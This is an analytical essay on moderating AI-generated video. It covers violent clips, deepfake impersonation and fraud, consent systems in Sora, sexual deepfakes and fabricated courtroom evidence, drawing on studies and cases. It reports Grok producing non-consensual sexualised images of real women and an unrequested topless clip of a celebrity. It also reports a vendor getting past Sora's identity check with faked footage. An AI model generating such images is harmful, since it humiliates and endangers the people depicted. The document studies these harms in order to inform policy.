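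This reasoning is a good objection to strict rules based only on the medium. A novel can describe torture at length, including the victim's thoughts, which a camera cannot record. Every factor that a reviewer weighs in a clip, including consent, duration and outcome, can also appear in prose. Film classifiers partly accept this point. Under the BBFC's guide to violence, a detailed verbal description can raise a film's rating.

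In *Burstyn*, the Court left room for film and print to have different rules, because each medium has its own problems. It didn't decide whether a state could censor obscene films under a clearly drawn law. Review boards also survived, although *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) required them to approve a film promptly or go to court to stop it. These cases limit governments, so a private company can set stricter rules for its own generator. Still, the company should take from *Burstyn* the burden of explaining what a video adds. Saying that a video shows a killing is not enough, because a novel can show one too. The explanation should identify something the novel lacks, such as a realistic close-up of the killing that lasts 20 seconds.

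### Distress after graphic footage

One possible reason for stricter rules is that graphic footage distresses people. Much of the evidence comes from studies of how people responded to coverage of real attacks. In *Media's Role in Broadcasting Acute Stress Following the Boston Marathon Bombings*, Holman, Garfin and Silver (2014) surveyed 4,675 American adults, including 846 in Boston and 941 in New York, two to four weeks after the attack in April 2013. Participants reported their acute stress symptoms, how much coverage they had followed in the week after the bombings, and whether they had been directly exposed to the attack.

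The researchers adjusted for demographics, mental health before the bombings and earlier experience of similar events. Following six or more hours of coverage a day was associated with a symptom score 15.6 points higher, and direct exposure to the bombings with a score 5.7 points higher. On average, people who followed the most coverage reported more stress than people who had been close to the attack.

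That measure counted hours of all coverage, including radio and print, so it can't isolate the effect of moving pictures. Holman, Garfin, Lubens and Silver (2020) later used the same survey to look at what people had seen. Exposure to bloody images was associated with more stress symptoms and poorer everyday functioning, even after they accounted for total hours. This is closer to the question a reviewer faces, but it doesn't separate photographs from video.

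These correlations also cannot show that the images caused the distress. Frightened people may look for more coverage, and someone with a friend in Boston has reason to both watch and worry. Thompson, Jones, Holman and Silver (2019) followed 4,165 Americans for three years, from the Boston bombings to the 2016 shooting at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando. They found that heavy exposure to coverage predicted later distress, which in turn predicted heavier exposure to coverage of the next attack. Redmond, Jones, Holman and Silver (2019) found that about a fifth of their American sample had watched at least part of an Islamic State beheading video, and that people who already feared terrorism were more likely to have watched.

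Experiments can deal with this problem by deciding who watches what. Psychologists who study trauma regularly show volunteers films of injury and death, and many have unwanted memories of the scenes over the following days. So footage can cause at least short-lived distress. But these experiments rarely compare a film with stills or a written account of the same events. Neither the experiments nor the surveys can show how people react to a violent clip they know is artificial. The surveys also concern hours of exposure to a national tragedy, so they are more useful for deciding what a feed should keep showing people than whether a single 20-second clip should exist.

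This evidence supports warnings, age limits and limits on repetition, but it is too weak to show that violent videos generally harm viewers more than the same scenes in another form.

### Two clips that share a frame

Suppose a reviewer for a general-audience platform receives two realistic 20-second clips, both with invented adult characters. The clips share one frame, in which a man kneels over a woman lying on her back on a beach at dusk. His hands are on her chest, and she is gripping his wrist.

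In one clip, the man drags the woman out of the surf and finds she isn't breathing. He presses on her chest for ten seconds. She coughs and grabs his wrist, and he stops at once and rolls her onto her side. In the other, the two are arguing when he knocks her down. He leans his weight on her chest for ten seconds while she grips his wrist and tries to pull it away. The camera moves in on her face until she stops moving, and stays there for the last four seconds.

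His hands are on her chest for ten seconds in both clips, so duration doesn't distinguish the rescue from the attack. The beginnings are more informative, since he finds her in danger in the rescue and puts her in danger in the attack. Her grip on his wrist shows that she is recovering in the first case and resisting in the second. His response to it matters even more, because the rescuer stops and the attacker carries on. The rescue also ends with her breathing, while the attack ends with her apparently dead, after a close-up that adds nothing to the viewer's understanding of what happened.

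The reviewer should allow the rescue, perhaps with a warning for young children. The attack has a sustained focus on suffering, which counts against a 15 rating for a film. The surrounding story might justify it in a film for adults, but this clip has no such story and the platform's audience includes children. The reviewer should block it, or restrict it to adults if the platform has reliable age limits. If a passer-by pulled the man away after two seconds and the camera stayed at a distance, the clip would still depict an assault, but an age limit of 12 or 15 might be enough.

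Suppose someone posts only the three seconds around the shared frame. The reviewer can't tell from the footage alone whether it comes from the rescue or the attack. The caption might help, as might the original prompt if the platform's own generator made the clip. If the caption mentions first aid and nothing contradicts it, the reviewer should leave the clip up. If the caption invites people to enjoy watching a woman suffocate, the reviewer should remove the clip, even if it came from the rescue.

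## Judging impersonation of real people

The man and woman on the beach are invented, so a reviewer only has to judge what they do. But a clip that appears to show a real person can do harm even if nothing violent or sexual happens in it. For example, a fake video of a finance director asking for a payment can be used for fraud, although every frame shows an ordinary office scene.

A false likeness can harm viewers who believe it, and it can harm the person it depicts whether or not anyone believes it. This affects the choice of remedy, because an "AI-generated" label may stop viewers from being fooled but does nothing for someone who never agreed to appear in the clip.

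### What time adds to a false likeness

Unlike a fake photograph, a fake video has to keep a face right while the person turns, speaks and reacts. If it succeeds, viewers see lips that match the words, and they can recognise the person's voice and perhaps a familiar way of pausing or tilting the head. If the face also stays the same after a cut to another angle, the clip looks more like something a camera crew recorded. On a live call, the impersonated person can even appear to answer questions.

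Some of these elements are easier to forge than others. *What I See is What I Hear* (Pasternak, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) describes what a forger needs for each. A single picture can be enough to put someone's face on another person's body. A short sample of speech is enough to clone a voice that can speak any sentence the forger types. Redrawing someone's mouth to match new words requires minutes of footage of that person talking. A private individual with one photograph and a voicemail greeting is therefore vulnerable to some of these forgeries, and a politician with hours of interviews online is vulnerable to all of them.

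Sound and motion also give a forger more to get wrong. A badly imitated voice can expose a fake that people would have believed as a written quotation, so the effect of adding sound and motion depends on how good the forgery is.

### Experiments with real clips and older fakes

Video seems to make people more willing to believe that something happened. In *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021) tested this on 7,609 Americans, using 48 political advertisements and 24 popular YouTube videos about COVID-19. For each message, people watched the clip, read a transcript that also described the pictures, or received nothing.

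Viewers were more confident than readers that the events had taken place, by 0.26 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.28 in the other. They also agreed more with the message, but only by 0.08 and 0.11. If the ratings follow a bell curve, then in about 58 of 100 random pairs of one viewer and one reader, the viewer would be more confident that the events took place, but in only 52 or 53 would the viewer agree more with the message.

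The second result is reassuring about propaganda but less so about impersonation. One clip showed Senator Bernie Sanders calling for free public colleges, and the belief question was whether he had said it. If the clip had been fake, the belief that he said it would itself have been the harm, even among viewers who disagreed with him.

Those clips weren't deepfakes, though. For *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger worked with a professional actor and industry partners to fake a scandal about Elizabeth Warren, who had run for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination. They placed it in an imitation Facebook feed as a video, an audio clip or text. The study ran in autumn 2020 with 5,724 participants, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. The video deceived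 42% of those who saw it, the audio 44% and the text 42%.

In a second task, the same people tried to pick out the fakes among eight news clips. They did best on a fake of Donald Trump announcing his resignation, which 89% identified. Only 21% identified the fake of Hillary Clinton making an uncontroversial point about her opponent's tax plan. A reviewer who looks only for outrageous statements will therefore miss the fakes that viewers are most likely to believe.

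Sound and motion made the fakes of that period easier to detect. In *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video*, Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022) asked 501 people to judge whether 32 speeches attributed to Joe Biden and Donald Trump were real. Half were fabricated.

| What people received | Speeches judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Transcript | 57% |
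| Silent video | 64% |
| Silent video with subtitles | 69% |
| Audio | 81% |
| Video with sound | 86% |

People relied much more on how the presidents spoke than on what they said to tell real videos from fake ones. This advantage shrank when the fake voices improved. In a later experiment with better fakes, people caught 83% of the videos in which an actor imitated the president and 72% of those with a synthetic voice.

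### Current fakes are harder to catch

In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) used seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026 to make five-second clips of one person speaking to a camera, at a podium or in a studio. People caught 52.6% of these fakes, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% in two other recent collections.

The paper's subtitle, "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore", overstates the result a little. A coin toss would catch half the fakes but also label half the real clips fake. The participants called only 24% of the real clips fake, so with equal numbers of real and fake clips they would have been right about 64% of the time. That matches the figure for silent video in the table above, and the DF26 clips were silent too, so some of the apparent fall since the older studies may be due to the missing sound. The comparison with the two other collections is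 better evidence that the fakes have improved, since people recognised real clips about equally well in all three.

Studies of other kinds of video give similar results. *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found 62.5% accuracy among 973 Americans who watched silent everyday scenes, some made with Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. *Synthetic Realities* (2026) found that 87 people were right 60% of the time about historical, film and nature footage. None of this research tests whether people can spot a fake of someone they know. Most speakers in DF26 were presumably strangers to the viewers, who couldn't have noticed if a mannerism was wrong.

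People who can hear the sound can still be good at spotting altered footage. Pasternak and colleagues showed 80 people 30 clips each, some of which had a forged voice, mouth or face. The 31 hearing participants were right 88.0% of the time. Deaf participants without cochlear implants caught 41.2% of the clips in which only the voice was false. A lifelike voice does little to help deceive people who can't hear it, but they also can't use the flaws in a bad one to spot the forgery. The researchers also point out that altering a recording leaves traces that a wholly generated clip doesn't have, such as a mismatch between the new voice and the original face.

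Detection software has no obvious advantage. Shykula and colleagues tested detectors on a scale where 100 is perfect and 50 is no better than guessing. A detector that compares frames over time scored 94.3 on an established collection and 49.8 on DF26. The best score on DF26, 69.7, came from a detector that examines frames separately. All of these detectors were trained on a 2019 collection of altered faces, so training on newer material might help. For now, a platform's impersonation rule shouldn't depend on a detector classifying a clip as synthetic.

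### Whether better fakes persuade more

A fake that is harder to catch isn't necessarily more persuasive than a written lie, and recent experiments have produced conflicting results. Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, tested fake scandals about sex, corruption and prejudice on 2,085 people. Videos damaged an innocent politician's reputation and made people less willing to vote for the politician, while text-only versions did not cause substantial damage. Videos made with AI and videos made with cruder editing had similar effects, which suggests that the use of video mattered more than how the forger made it.

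This conflicts with the Warren experiment, where text and video were about equally effective, perhaps because many Americans already had firm opinions about Warren. In *Let's Get Reel* (2026), an experiment on foreign policy, an AI-generated video changed people's feelings and policy preferences no more than a long written account did, and marginally less than the account with AI-generated pictures. This is only indirect evidence about impersonation, because the experiment tested a scenario rather than a false statement by a known person.

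Utah Valley University's *Study Finds AI-Generated Videos Influence Voters as Effectively as Authentic Political Content* (2026) reports that only 15 to 19% of participants correctly identified deepfakes, and that the deepfakes changed opinions about as much as authentic videos did. The announcement gives no sample size, and comparing two kinds of video can't show whether text would have changed opinions as much.

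Experts tend to fear video most. In *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation* (2026), 54 of them gave video deepfakes an average threat rating of 6.19 out of 7, against 5.57 for text, although they rated text highest for health. But in *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods*, Valenzuela and Herasimenka (2026) draw on an international panel's review of 24 trials with more than 33,000 participants to argue that text is the more immediate and persuasive risk, partly because people have become suspicious of pictures. They acknowledge that generators improve faster than researchers can publish.

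None of these experiments shows people a current generator's video of someone they know well, with a convincing voice, and compares it with the same words in text and audio. For now, the evidence seems to suggest that video has a modest advantage in making people believe an event took place. It is unclear whether video also has an advantage in changing what they think about the event.

### What remains after a warning

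Many proposals for dealing with deepfakes rely on labels. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) tested how well a label works when viewers see it before the clip. In the second experiment, Americans watched a minute of what looked like secret footage of a local official in a bar, admitting to taking a bribe. The researchers counted how many people judged him guilty and cited the video as a reason.

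| What people saw | Judged him guilty because of the video |
|---|---|
| Deepfake, no warning | 86.5% |
| Deepfake, after a reminder that deepfakes exist | 62.5% |
| Deepfake, after a warning that this video was one | 47.1% |
| Control, with the confession inaudible | 10.4% |

The specific warning removed about half of the video's effect. A third experiment used an AI-generated clip of a vegan influencer confessing that someone had seen her eating meat. A warning reduced the share of participants who believed the clip from 87.5% to 56.0%. Some may have doubted the warning, but that doesn't explain all of the remaining belief, because 15 of the 30 people who saw the warning and agreed that the video was fake still relied on it to conclude that she was guilty.

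However, the official and the influencer were fictional, and people may treat a fictional confession as a clue about the story they are meant to accept. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge this problem. They also didn't compare the video with a written version of the confession. People often keep relying on written claims after a correction, so the experiments don't show that this persistence is specific to video.

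In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 1,250 British participants each, using a video in which an AI-generated witness accused a fictional politician of a hit-and-run. The video kept about half of its effect even when a warning came with a voiceover describing the witness as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. The politician never appears in the video, so a rule that protects only people whose faces are shown would not help him. He needs a rule against false accusations, and the same rule could apply to a newspaper article.

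A full correction may do more than a label. In Dan's experiment, a journalist's fact-check greatly reduced the damage and sometimes eliminated it. But *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which fact-checks failed to undo all the harm. A clip can do harm even if it isn't very believable. In *Beyond Credibility* (2025), an experiment with 802 people, participants rated a deepfake low on credibility, but it still misled them about the facts and worsened their view of the politician. Labels are worth having, but a platform shouldn't treat one as a complete remedy for a damaging fake.

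### Fraud on video calls

In January 2024, an employee at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message, apparently from the chief financial officer, about a secret transaction. The employee suspected fraud, but then joined a video call in which the chief financial officer and several colleagues seemed to be present, and afterward made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about US$25 million). Hong Kong police said that everyone else on the call was fake. Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim.

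The police account suggests that this was not a live deepfake, as people often describe it, but footage that the fraudsters had apparently prepared in advance from public recordings. The employee hardly interacted with the others beyond an introduction. The call made the recordings convincing because people expect anyone they see in a meeting to be there. A checker that examined one of those recordings before the call would probably have found only a businessman discussing business.

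Later cases followed the same pattern. In March 2025, the finance director of a multinational company in Singapore sent about US$499,000 to fraudsters after a video call with people who appeared to be the company's executives. The director became suspicious when they asked for another US$1.4 million, and police in Singapore and Hong Kong recovered the first payment. In October 2024, Hong Kong police announced 27 arrests over a romance scam that had taken about US$46 million. The group used deepfakes on video calls, but also photographs, long message exchanges and a fake investment scheme, so it is not known how much of the money came from the use of video.

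This kind of fraud doesn't require video. Victims reported about $2.8 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024 from business email compromise, in which criminals usually pose as an executive or supplier by email. But a live fake can get past checks that would expose an email or a recording, such as asking for a video call or asking the person a question. Pasternak and colleagues note that criminals have already swapped faces during live calls. Ordinary products are moving in the same direction. *Dream machine* (2026), a survey of creative AI tools, lists PikaStream 1.0, which brings AI agents into live video calls.

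A live fake also leaves no finished clip to check before the victim sees it. A company that offers real-time face or voice replacement has to establish before the call whose likeness the customer is using, or monitor the call as it happens. Employers have a simpler defence, which is to have any employee who receives an unusual request hang up and call the person back on a number the company already holds. This works equally well against a fake email, voice or face.

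### Sexual deepfakes of adults

A sexual deepfake can harm someone even if every viewer knows it is fake. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot Grok to alter photographs of women, often by putting them in bikinis or transparent clothes, and Grok posted the results publicly. Many of the requests were replies to a woman's own photograph, so anyone reading the thread could see that the new picture was artificial. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, but it did not establish how many showed real people who hadn't consented.

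X first limited image generation on the site to paying subscribers. In mid-January it said it would stop Grok, for all users, from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Ofcom, the British regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January, and the European Commission opened one on 26 January. California's attorney general ordered xAI, the company behind Grok, to stop creating and distributing non-consensual sexual images. These official actions show that regulators considered the pictures serious enough to act on without evidence that anyone had mistaken them for real, although none of the actions was a finding that either company had broken the law.

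Most of the attention went to still images, but Grok could also make videos. Its video tool had offered a "spicy" setting since August 2025, when a reporter at The Verge found that it produced a topless clip of Taylor Swift from a prompt that hadn't asked for nudity. A video can show its victim speaking and performing a series of acts, apparently willingly, which may well make the experience worse. But the stills alone were enough to humiliate people, so the practice is wrong even without video.

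A fake sexual clip of a real person harms them even when viewers know it is fake, partly because someone else has decided how they will appear sexually, and to whom. The victim still has to work with colleagues who have seen it. People also make such clips to threaten women or drive them out of public life. Labeling the clip as fake does nothing to prevent that, and may even make the insult clearer.

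The hardest case is a clip that its maker never shows to anyone. The philosopher Carl Öhman described this problem in 2020 as the "pervert's dilemma". Most people think a private sexual fantasy about someone is permissible, and a deepfake that stays private can seem to differ from one only in the technology. Öhman argues that we can't judge deepfakes one at a time, because they belong to a wider practice that degrades women in particular. Unlike a fantasy, a file can also leak, and the person it shows bears that risk without having agreed to it. A company that generates the clip is also taking part, so it can reasonably refuse even if the user promises to keep the clip private.

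Recent laws partly reflect this view. The US *Take It Down Act* of 2025 covers publishing intimate forgeries that a reasonable person couldn't distinguish from authentic images, but prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone was fooled. In England and Wales, creating an intimate image of an adult without consent has been an offence since February 2026, even if nobody else sees it. Both laws cover photographs as well as video.

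### How consent systems work

If a rule depends on consent, the company running the generator needs a way to check who has given it. OpenAI built one for Sora 2. Users recorded their face and voice in the app to create what the company first called a cameo and later a character. They chose who could use it and could withdraw permission at any time. They could also see and delete any video that included it, even another user's unpublished draft. At launch, OpenAI blocked videos of other real people, refused to generate public figures from text, and restricted uploads of photographs that showed realistic people.

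Permission to use someone's face doesn't settle what they can be shown doing. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) gave the example of an owner who wanted their character to always wear a fedora. By March 2026, owners could turn on stricter limits on embarrassing situations and major changes to their appearance. This was a sensible change, because someone who lets friends put them in a dance video hasn't agreed to appear in every joke their friends want to make.

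OpenAI's own tests suggest that its filters worked slightly better on clips that used someone's likeness. They stopped 98.40% of sexual clips with a likeness and 96.04% of those without, and wrongly blocked 2.4% of harmless clips with a likeness and 3.8% of those without. But the published results have no category for ordinary scenes showing someone who never opted in. A fake video of a neighbour confessing to theft, for example, breaks the consent rule without being sexual or violent, and the results don't show how often the system would have caught such clips.

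Sora's consent system had several gaps. The actor Bryan Cranston appeared in Sora videos without having opted in, and in October 2025 OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened its safeguards. The same month, it paused depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate complained about disrespectful videos. King could not opt in, and OpenAI had treated historical figures more permissively than living ones. Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection, reported that it had got past the identity check with faked footage of well-known people. The company had a commercial interest in the result, but the weakness is plausible because the check relies on face and voice, and deepfake tools can forge both.

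In March 2026, OpenAI loosened the rule itself by letting users animate photographs of family and friends once they declared that everyone pictured had consented. OpenAI applied stricter filters to these clips than to characters and added watermarks when users shared them. But the assurance now came from the user, who might be the abuser. The right to see drafts and revoke access came only with a character, and someone in an uploaded photograph might not have known that the clip existed.

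The opt-in design was sounder than this declaration because it required consent from the person whose face would be used. But withdrawing consent could only stop new clips, not recall copies that people had already downloaded. The system also had no effect on other companies' generators or on open-weight models.

### What belongs to video and what belongs to any false likeness

A rule against sexual images of identifiable adults without their consent can use the same wording for photographs and videos, because the wrong is the same. A rule against falsely attributing statements to someone doesn't need separate wording for video either, since a forged quotation can also ruin a reputation. Video makes some of these fakes more convincing or more humiliating, which is a reason for heavier penalties or stricter thresholds.

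A policy written for pictures may protect only a face, so a likeness rule for video should also name the voice. The same clause would cover audio clips. A fake that responds in real time is much harder to fit into existing rules, because it gets past the questions people ask to check that someone is genuine, and it may leave nothing to review until the victim has lost money.

Suppose a reviewer receives three clips of the same government minister. In the first, she sings about her own budget in a clearly labelled parody. In the second, which has no label, she calmly announces a fictitious change to a tax deadline. The third is sexual and has "AI-generated" printed across every frame. The reviewer should normally allow the parody if the platform permits satire of public figures. The reviewer should remove the tax announcement, however dull it is, because people may act on it, and should remove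 the sexual clip regardless of its label.

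## Judging fabricated footage offered as proof

The fake tax announcement misleads people about what a minister said, but a clip can also mislead them about what happened. Someone could generate 15 seconds of a dam giving way above a real town and post it as news, and thousands of people might flee. The clip would contain no injury and no one's likeness, so a reviewer who looked only for violence and impersonation would let it through.

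### Invented disasters, wars and crimes

The same dam clip would be harmless in a disaster film. It does harm when people take it as footage of a real event, so a reviewer has to work out what event the poster claims it shows and what viewers will do if they believe it. The claim is usually in the caption, but it can also be in the picture, if the user asked for a broadcaster's logo or a security camera's time stamp. Without a caption or a detail like these, the company running the generator often can't tell whether the user is making a hoax or a film.

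Hoaxers can also fake events with still images or with video made without AI. In May 2023, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter, and American share prices dipped for a few minutes. In 2022, the makers of the video game *Arma 3* complained that people kept passing off its footage as scenes from the war in Ukraine. A rule against faked events should therefore cover every medium, as well as real footage posted with a false date or place.

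Video can still make a false report more specific. A picture of a burning block of flats doesn't show what started the fire, but a clip can show a missile hitting the building. Several clips of the same invented strike can seem to come from independent witnesses if they look as though they were filmed on different phones. Generators that accept reference pictures make it easier to keep the street and the building the same across clips. A reviewer who finds three matching clips should check whether they come from separate sources before counting them as three pieces of evidence.

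### Confessing to what a video shows

*Innocent But Proven Guilty* (Nash and Wade, 2008) tested whether students at the University of Warwick would reject a fake video of something they did themselves. The researchers filmed each student gambling with fake money on quiz questions. After a correct answer, a green tick appeared on the screen and the student took money from the bank. After a wrong answer, a red cross appeared and the student had to pay money back. The researchers then replaced a tick with a cross in the recording, so that the student seemed to have taken money after a wrong answer.

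Two or three hours later, an experimenter accused the student of doing this and asked for a signed confession, which meant giving up the £6 payment. Half the students watched the doctored clip, and the other half only heard that a video existed. Afterwards, someone posing as another participant chatted with each student in a waiting room, and the researchers secretly recorded the conversation to find out what the student believed. In the first experiment, 30 students were each accused of one offence, while in the second, another 30 were each accused of three, which was harder to believe.

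| | Heard about the video | Watched the video |
|---|---|---|
| One offence: signed | 100% | 100% |
| One offence: fully believed they had done it | 60% | 67% |
| Three offences: signed | 93% | 93% |
| Three offences: fully believed they had done it | 13% | 73% |

Watching the video made no difference to how many people signed, but in the second experiment it made a large difference to how many believed the accusation. The groups were small, so 13% and 73% are two and eleven people out of 15. If partial belief counts, the figures for the second experiment are 60% and 87%, and the researchers could not rule out that this smaller gap was due to chance.

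Motion probably mattered in this forgery, because the viewer has to see which way the money goes. A single frame would look innocent, since an honest student paying money back also has a hand on the bank's pile while a red cross is on the screen. But Nash and Wade didn't test a sequence of stills, which might have worked as well. They compared seeing the video with hearing about it, and some students who only heard about it were convinced too. They also had no group that was accused without any mention of a video, so we can't tell from the experiments how many people would have confessed anyway.

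Most of those who believed the video didn't remember taking the money. One student admitted having no memory of it but said, "I've looked at the video, and it's kind of quite clear." Only two of the 15 who watched the clip in the second experiment described how they had taken the money. The students had seen the experimenter start the camera, so they had good reason to trust the recording over their own memory of a minor mistake. Someone accused of a stabbing would presumably be much harder to convince.

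### Vouching for something that never happened

A false witness statement can do more damage than a false confession, because someone other than the person who makes it suffers the consequences. Wade, Green and Nash (2010), in *Can fabricated evidence induce false eyewitness testimony?*, used a similar gambling task, but the person who appeared to cheat was a member of the research team sitting next to the participant. The researchers asked people to sign a statement only if they had seen the cheating themselves.

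University of Warwick's *Fake video dramatically alters eyewitness accounts* reports results for 60 participants in three equal groups. Nearly 40% of those who watched the doctored video signed at once, and another 10% signed when asked again. Of those who only heard that a video existed, 10% signed, as did about 5% of those who heard only the accusation. The effect of seeing the clip is smaller in the paper's abstract but still substantial, with viewers three times as likely to sign as the others.

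The participants were busy with their own questions and may never have watched their neighbour closely. Some may have signed because they thought the video had settled the matter. The university's announcement therefore goes too far when it interprets the signatures as a sign that people believed the video over their own eyes. Either way, a court would have the same problem with such a witness, whose statement seems to confirm the video independently but actually comes from it.

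### When text works as well

*Face/Off* (Murphy, Ching and colleagues, 2023) found no such advantage for video. Its 436 participants read short descriptions of remakes of well-known films, some real and some invented, such as a version of *The Matrix* starring Will Smith. For half the films they also watched a clip, which was a deepfake if the remake was invented.

| Invented remake | "Remembered" after text and deepfake | "Remembered" after text alone |
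|---|---|---|
| *The Shining* | 40% | 39% |
| *The Matrix* | 39% | 45% |
| *Indiana Jones* | 42% | 44% |
| *Captain Marvel* | 75% | 70% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The researchers counted people as having "remembered" a film if they said they had seen it, seen clips of it or heard of it. Someone who had just watched the deepfake could reasonably say they had seen a clip. This should have favoured the deepfakes, which makes the finding that they did no better than text more convincing. The *Captain Marvel* figures may be high because a real film of that name had come out in 2019.

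Murphy and colleagues suggest that text can be effective because readers have to picture the event and may later mistake what they imagined for a memory. They cite an earlier experiment in which 80% of people who read a false account of a childhood balloon ride formed a false memory of it, compared with 50% of those who saw a doctored photograph.

Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) compared stills and video more closely in *Synthetic Human Memories*. They showed 200 people 24 photographs, had them play Pac-Man for two minutes, and then showed each person the set again in one of four forms: the original photographs, an AI-edited version, five-second AI-generated videos made from the originals, or videos made from the edited version. The editing changed 12 of the pictures, for example by adding a military vehicle or removing a bride's smile. Participants then answered questions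 about the original photographs.

| What people saw the second time | False memories, out of 12 | Correct memories, out of 12 | Confidence in false memories, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 2.27 | 7.94 | 4.54 |
| Videos of the originals | 2.84 | 6.98 | 4.38 |
| Edited photographs | 3.77 | 6.47 | 5.03 |
| Videos of the edited photographs | 4.64 | 5.26 | 5.41 |

Editing the photographs had a larger effect than animating them. Animating the edited pictures added slightly less than one false memory per person. The researchers don't report that difference as statistically significant, but they do report significant differences in correct memories and in confidence. So video seems to make an edited picture somewhat more misleading, though the edited stills misled people too. These effects appeared even though the second set of images was labeled as enhanced.

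The experiments seem to conflict partly because they measured different things. A recording of a student's own hands is strong evidence of what those hands did, so seeing it should be more convincing than hearing about it. A film clip is hardly better evidence that a remake exists than a sentence saying so, particularly for someone who has no reason to doubt the sentence. Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested memory for small details in pictures that people had seen briefly, and a moving copy gave people more false detail to absorb. Averaging these results into one figure for the power of video would be a mistake. Fabricated footage is probably most dangerous when people trust the camera and have a weak memory of the event or none.

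### Real footage dismissed as fake

If people know that anyone can fake a video, a guilty person can call a real one fake. Lawyers and political scientists call this the liar's dividend.

Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick looked for a related effect in 2020, using a deepfake in which Barack Obama seems to insult Donald Trump. People who saw it without the part that reveals the trick were no more likely to be deceived than people who saw the whole video, but they were more likely to be unsure. Those who were unsure trusted news on social media less. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a 2025 review, cites this as evidence that deepfakes can harm trust in authentic information. But trusting news on social media less in general is different from rejecting a particular recording.

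Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the more specific claim. They gave Americans reports of real political scandals, followed in some cases by the politician's false claim that the story was misinformation. The denials won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but not when they had watched it on video. This suggests that an innocent politician would also have trouble denying a convincing fake. The experiments predate realistic text-to-video generators, so denials of real footage may work better now.

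Courts already hear such denials. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) describes guidance telling Canadian judges not to accept a claim of fakery just because the technology exists, but also not to reject it without considering it. In one of its examples, *R. v. Medow*, an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes were improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage. In the American case *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a judge set aside a verdict for the defence because the defence lawyer had told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were manufactured.

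### How an American court authenticates a video

Rule 901(a) of the *Federal Rules of Evidence* requires a party offering a video in federal court to produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the video is what the party says it is. The same standard applies to a letter or a photograph. If a shop's camera recorded a robbery, the shopkeeper can testify that the video shows what she saw. If she wasn't there, someone can explain how the system records and stores its footage. The judge can admit the video if a reasonable jury could find it genuine, even if the judge isn't convinced that it is. The other side can then try to persuade the jury that it is fake.

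The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), a group of judges and lawyers that proposes changes to the federal rules, acknowledges that this is a low standard. It works well if fakes are rare or jurors can spot them. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) summarises a paper that questions whether jurors can spot them. That doubt is reasonable, because viewers caught only about half of the current fakes discussed earlier.

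In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield, Inc.*, a California housing dispute, the judge spotted the fakes. The plaintiffs, who had no lawyer, asked for judgment without a trial and submitted videos of supposed witnesses. According to Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts*, Judge Victoria Kolakowski found that the person in two of them spoke in a monotone, didn't pause where a speaker normally would, and had mouth movements that didn't match the words. EDRM, an organisation for people who work with electronic evidence, quotes her observation that the video looped. The plaintiffs had also submitted what looked like real footage of the same woman, so the judge could compare the two.

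Other clues came from outside the footage. At a hearing in June 2025, one plaintiff said that some of the witnesses were dead or unreachable. eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025) reports that the file's metadata listed an iPhone 6 Plus running software from long before Apple introduced its AI features, which the judge saw as a problem for the plaintiff. The judge dismissed the case on 9 September 2025 and barred the plaintiffs from bringing it again. TechSpot's *Judge dismisses lawsuit twice due to alleged deepfake video testimony* adds that in November she refused to reconsider.

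Motion and sound helped expose this fraud, because a still would have shown neither the loop nor the badly matched lips. A current generator would probably avoid both mistakes. The questions about the witnesses and the file would still be useful, and a judge could ask similar ones about a forged written statement.

*Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports a Texas case in which a confidential informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material, and a federal indictment followed. The government later had the case dismissed, and the fabrication became public in court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that the informant used AI, but the case shows that fabricated footage can lead to criminal charges before anyone tests it in court.

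### The proposed federal rules

The advisory committee has drafted two rules on AI evidence, and neither is in force as of December 2026. Only draft Rule 901(c) deals with deepfakes. Under it, a party who says that AI fabricated an exhibit must first present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. If the party does so, the other side must convince the judge that the exhibit is more likely than not authentic.

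In the robbery case, if the defendant said only that the video could be a deepfake, his challenge would fail. If he produced a repair bill showing that the camera was broken that night, the prosecution would have to offer more than the shopkeeper's testimony. The committee explains in its note that a witness may sincerely believe that a fake is genuine, and Wade and colleagues' experiment illustrates this danger.

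The first step protects people with genuine footage from having to defend every clip. It could be unfair to a defendant who can't afford a forensic expert, so a judge should at least make sure the defendant can examine the original file before ruling on whether he has shown enough.

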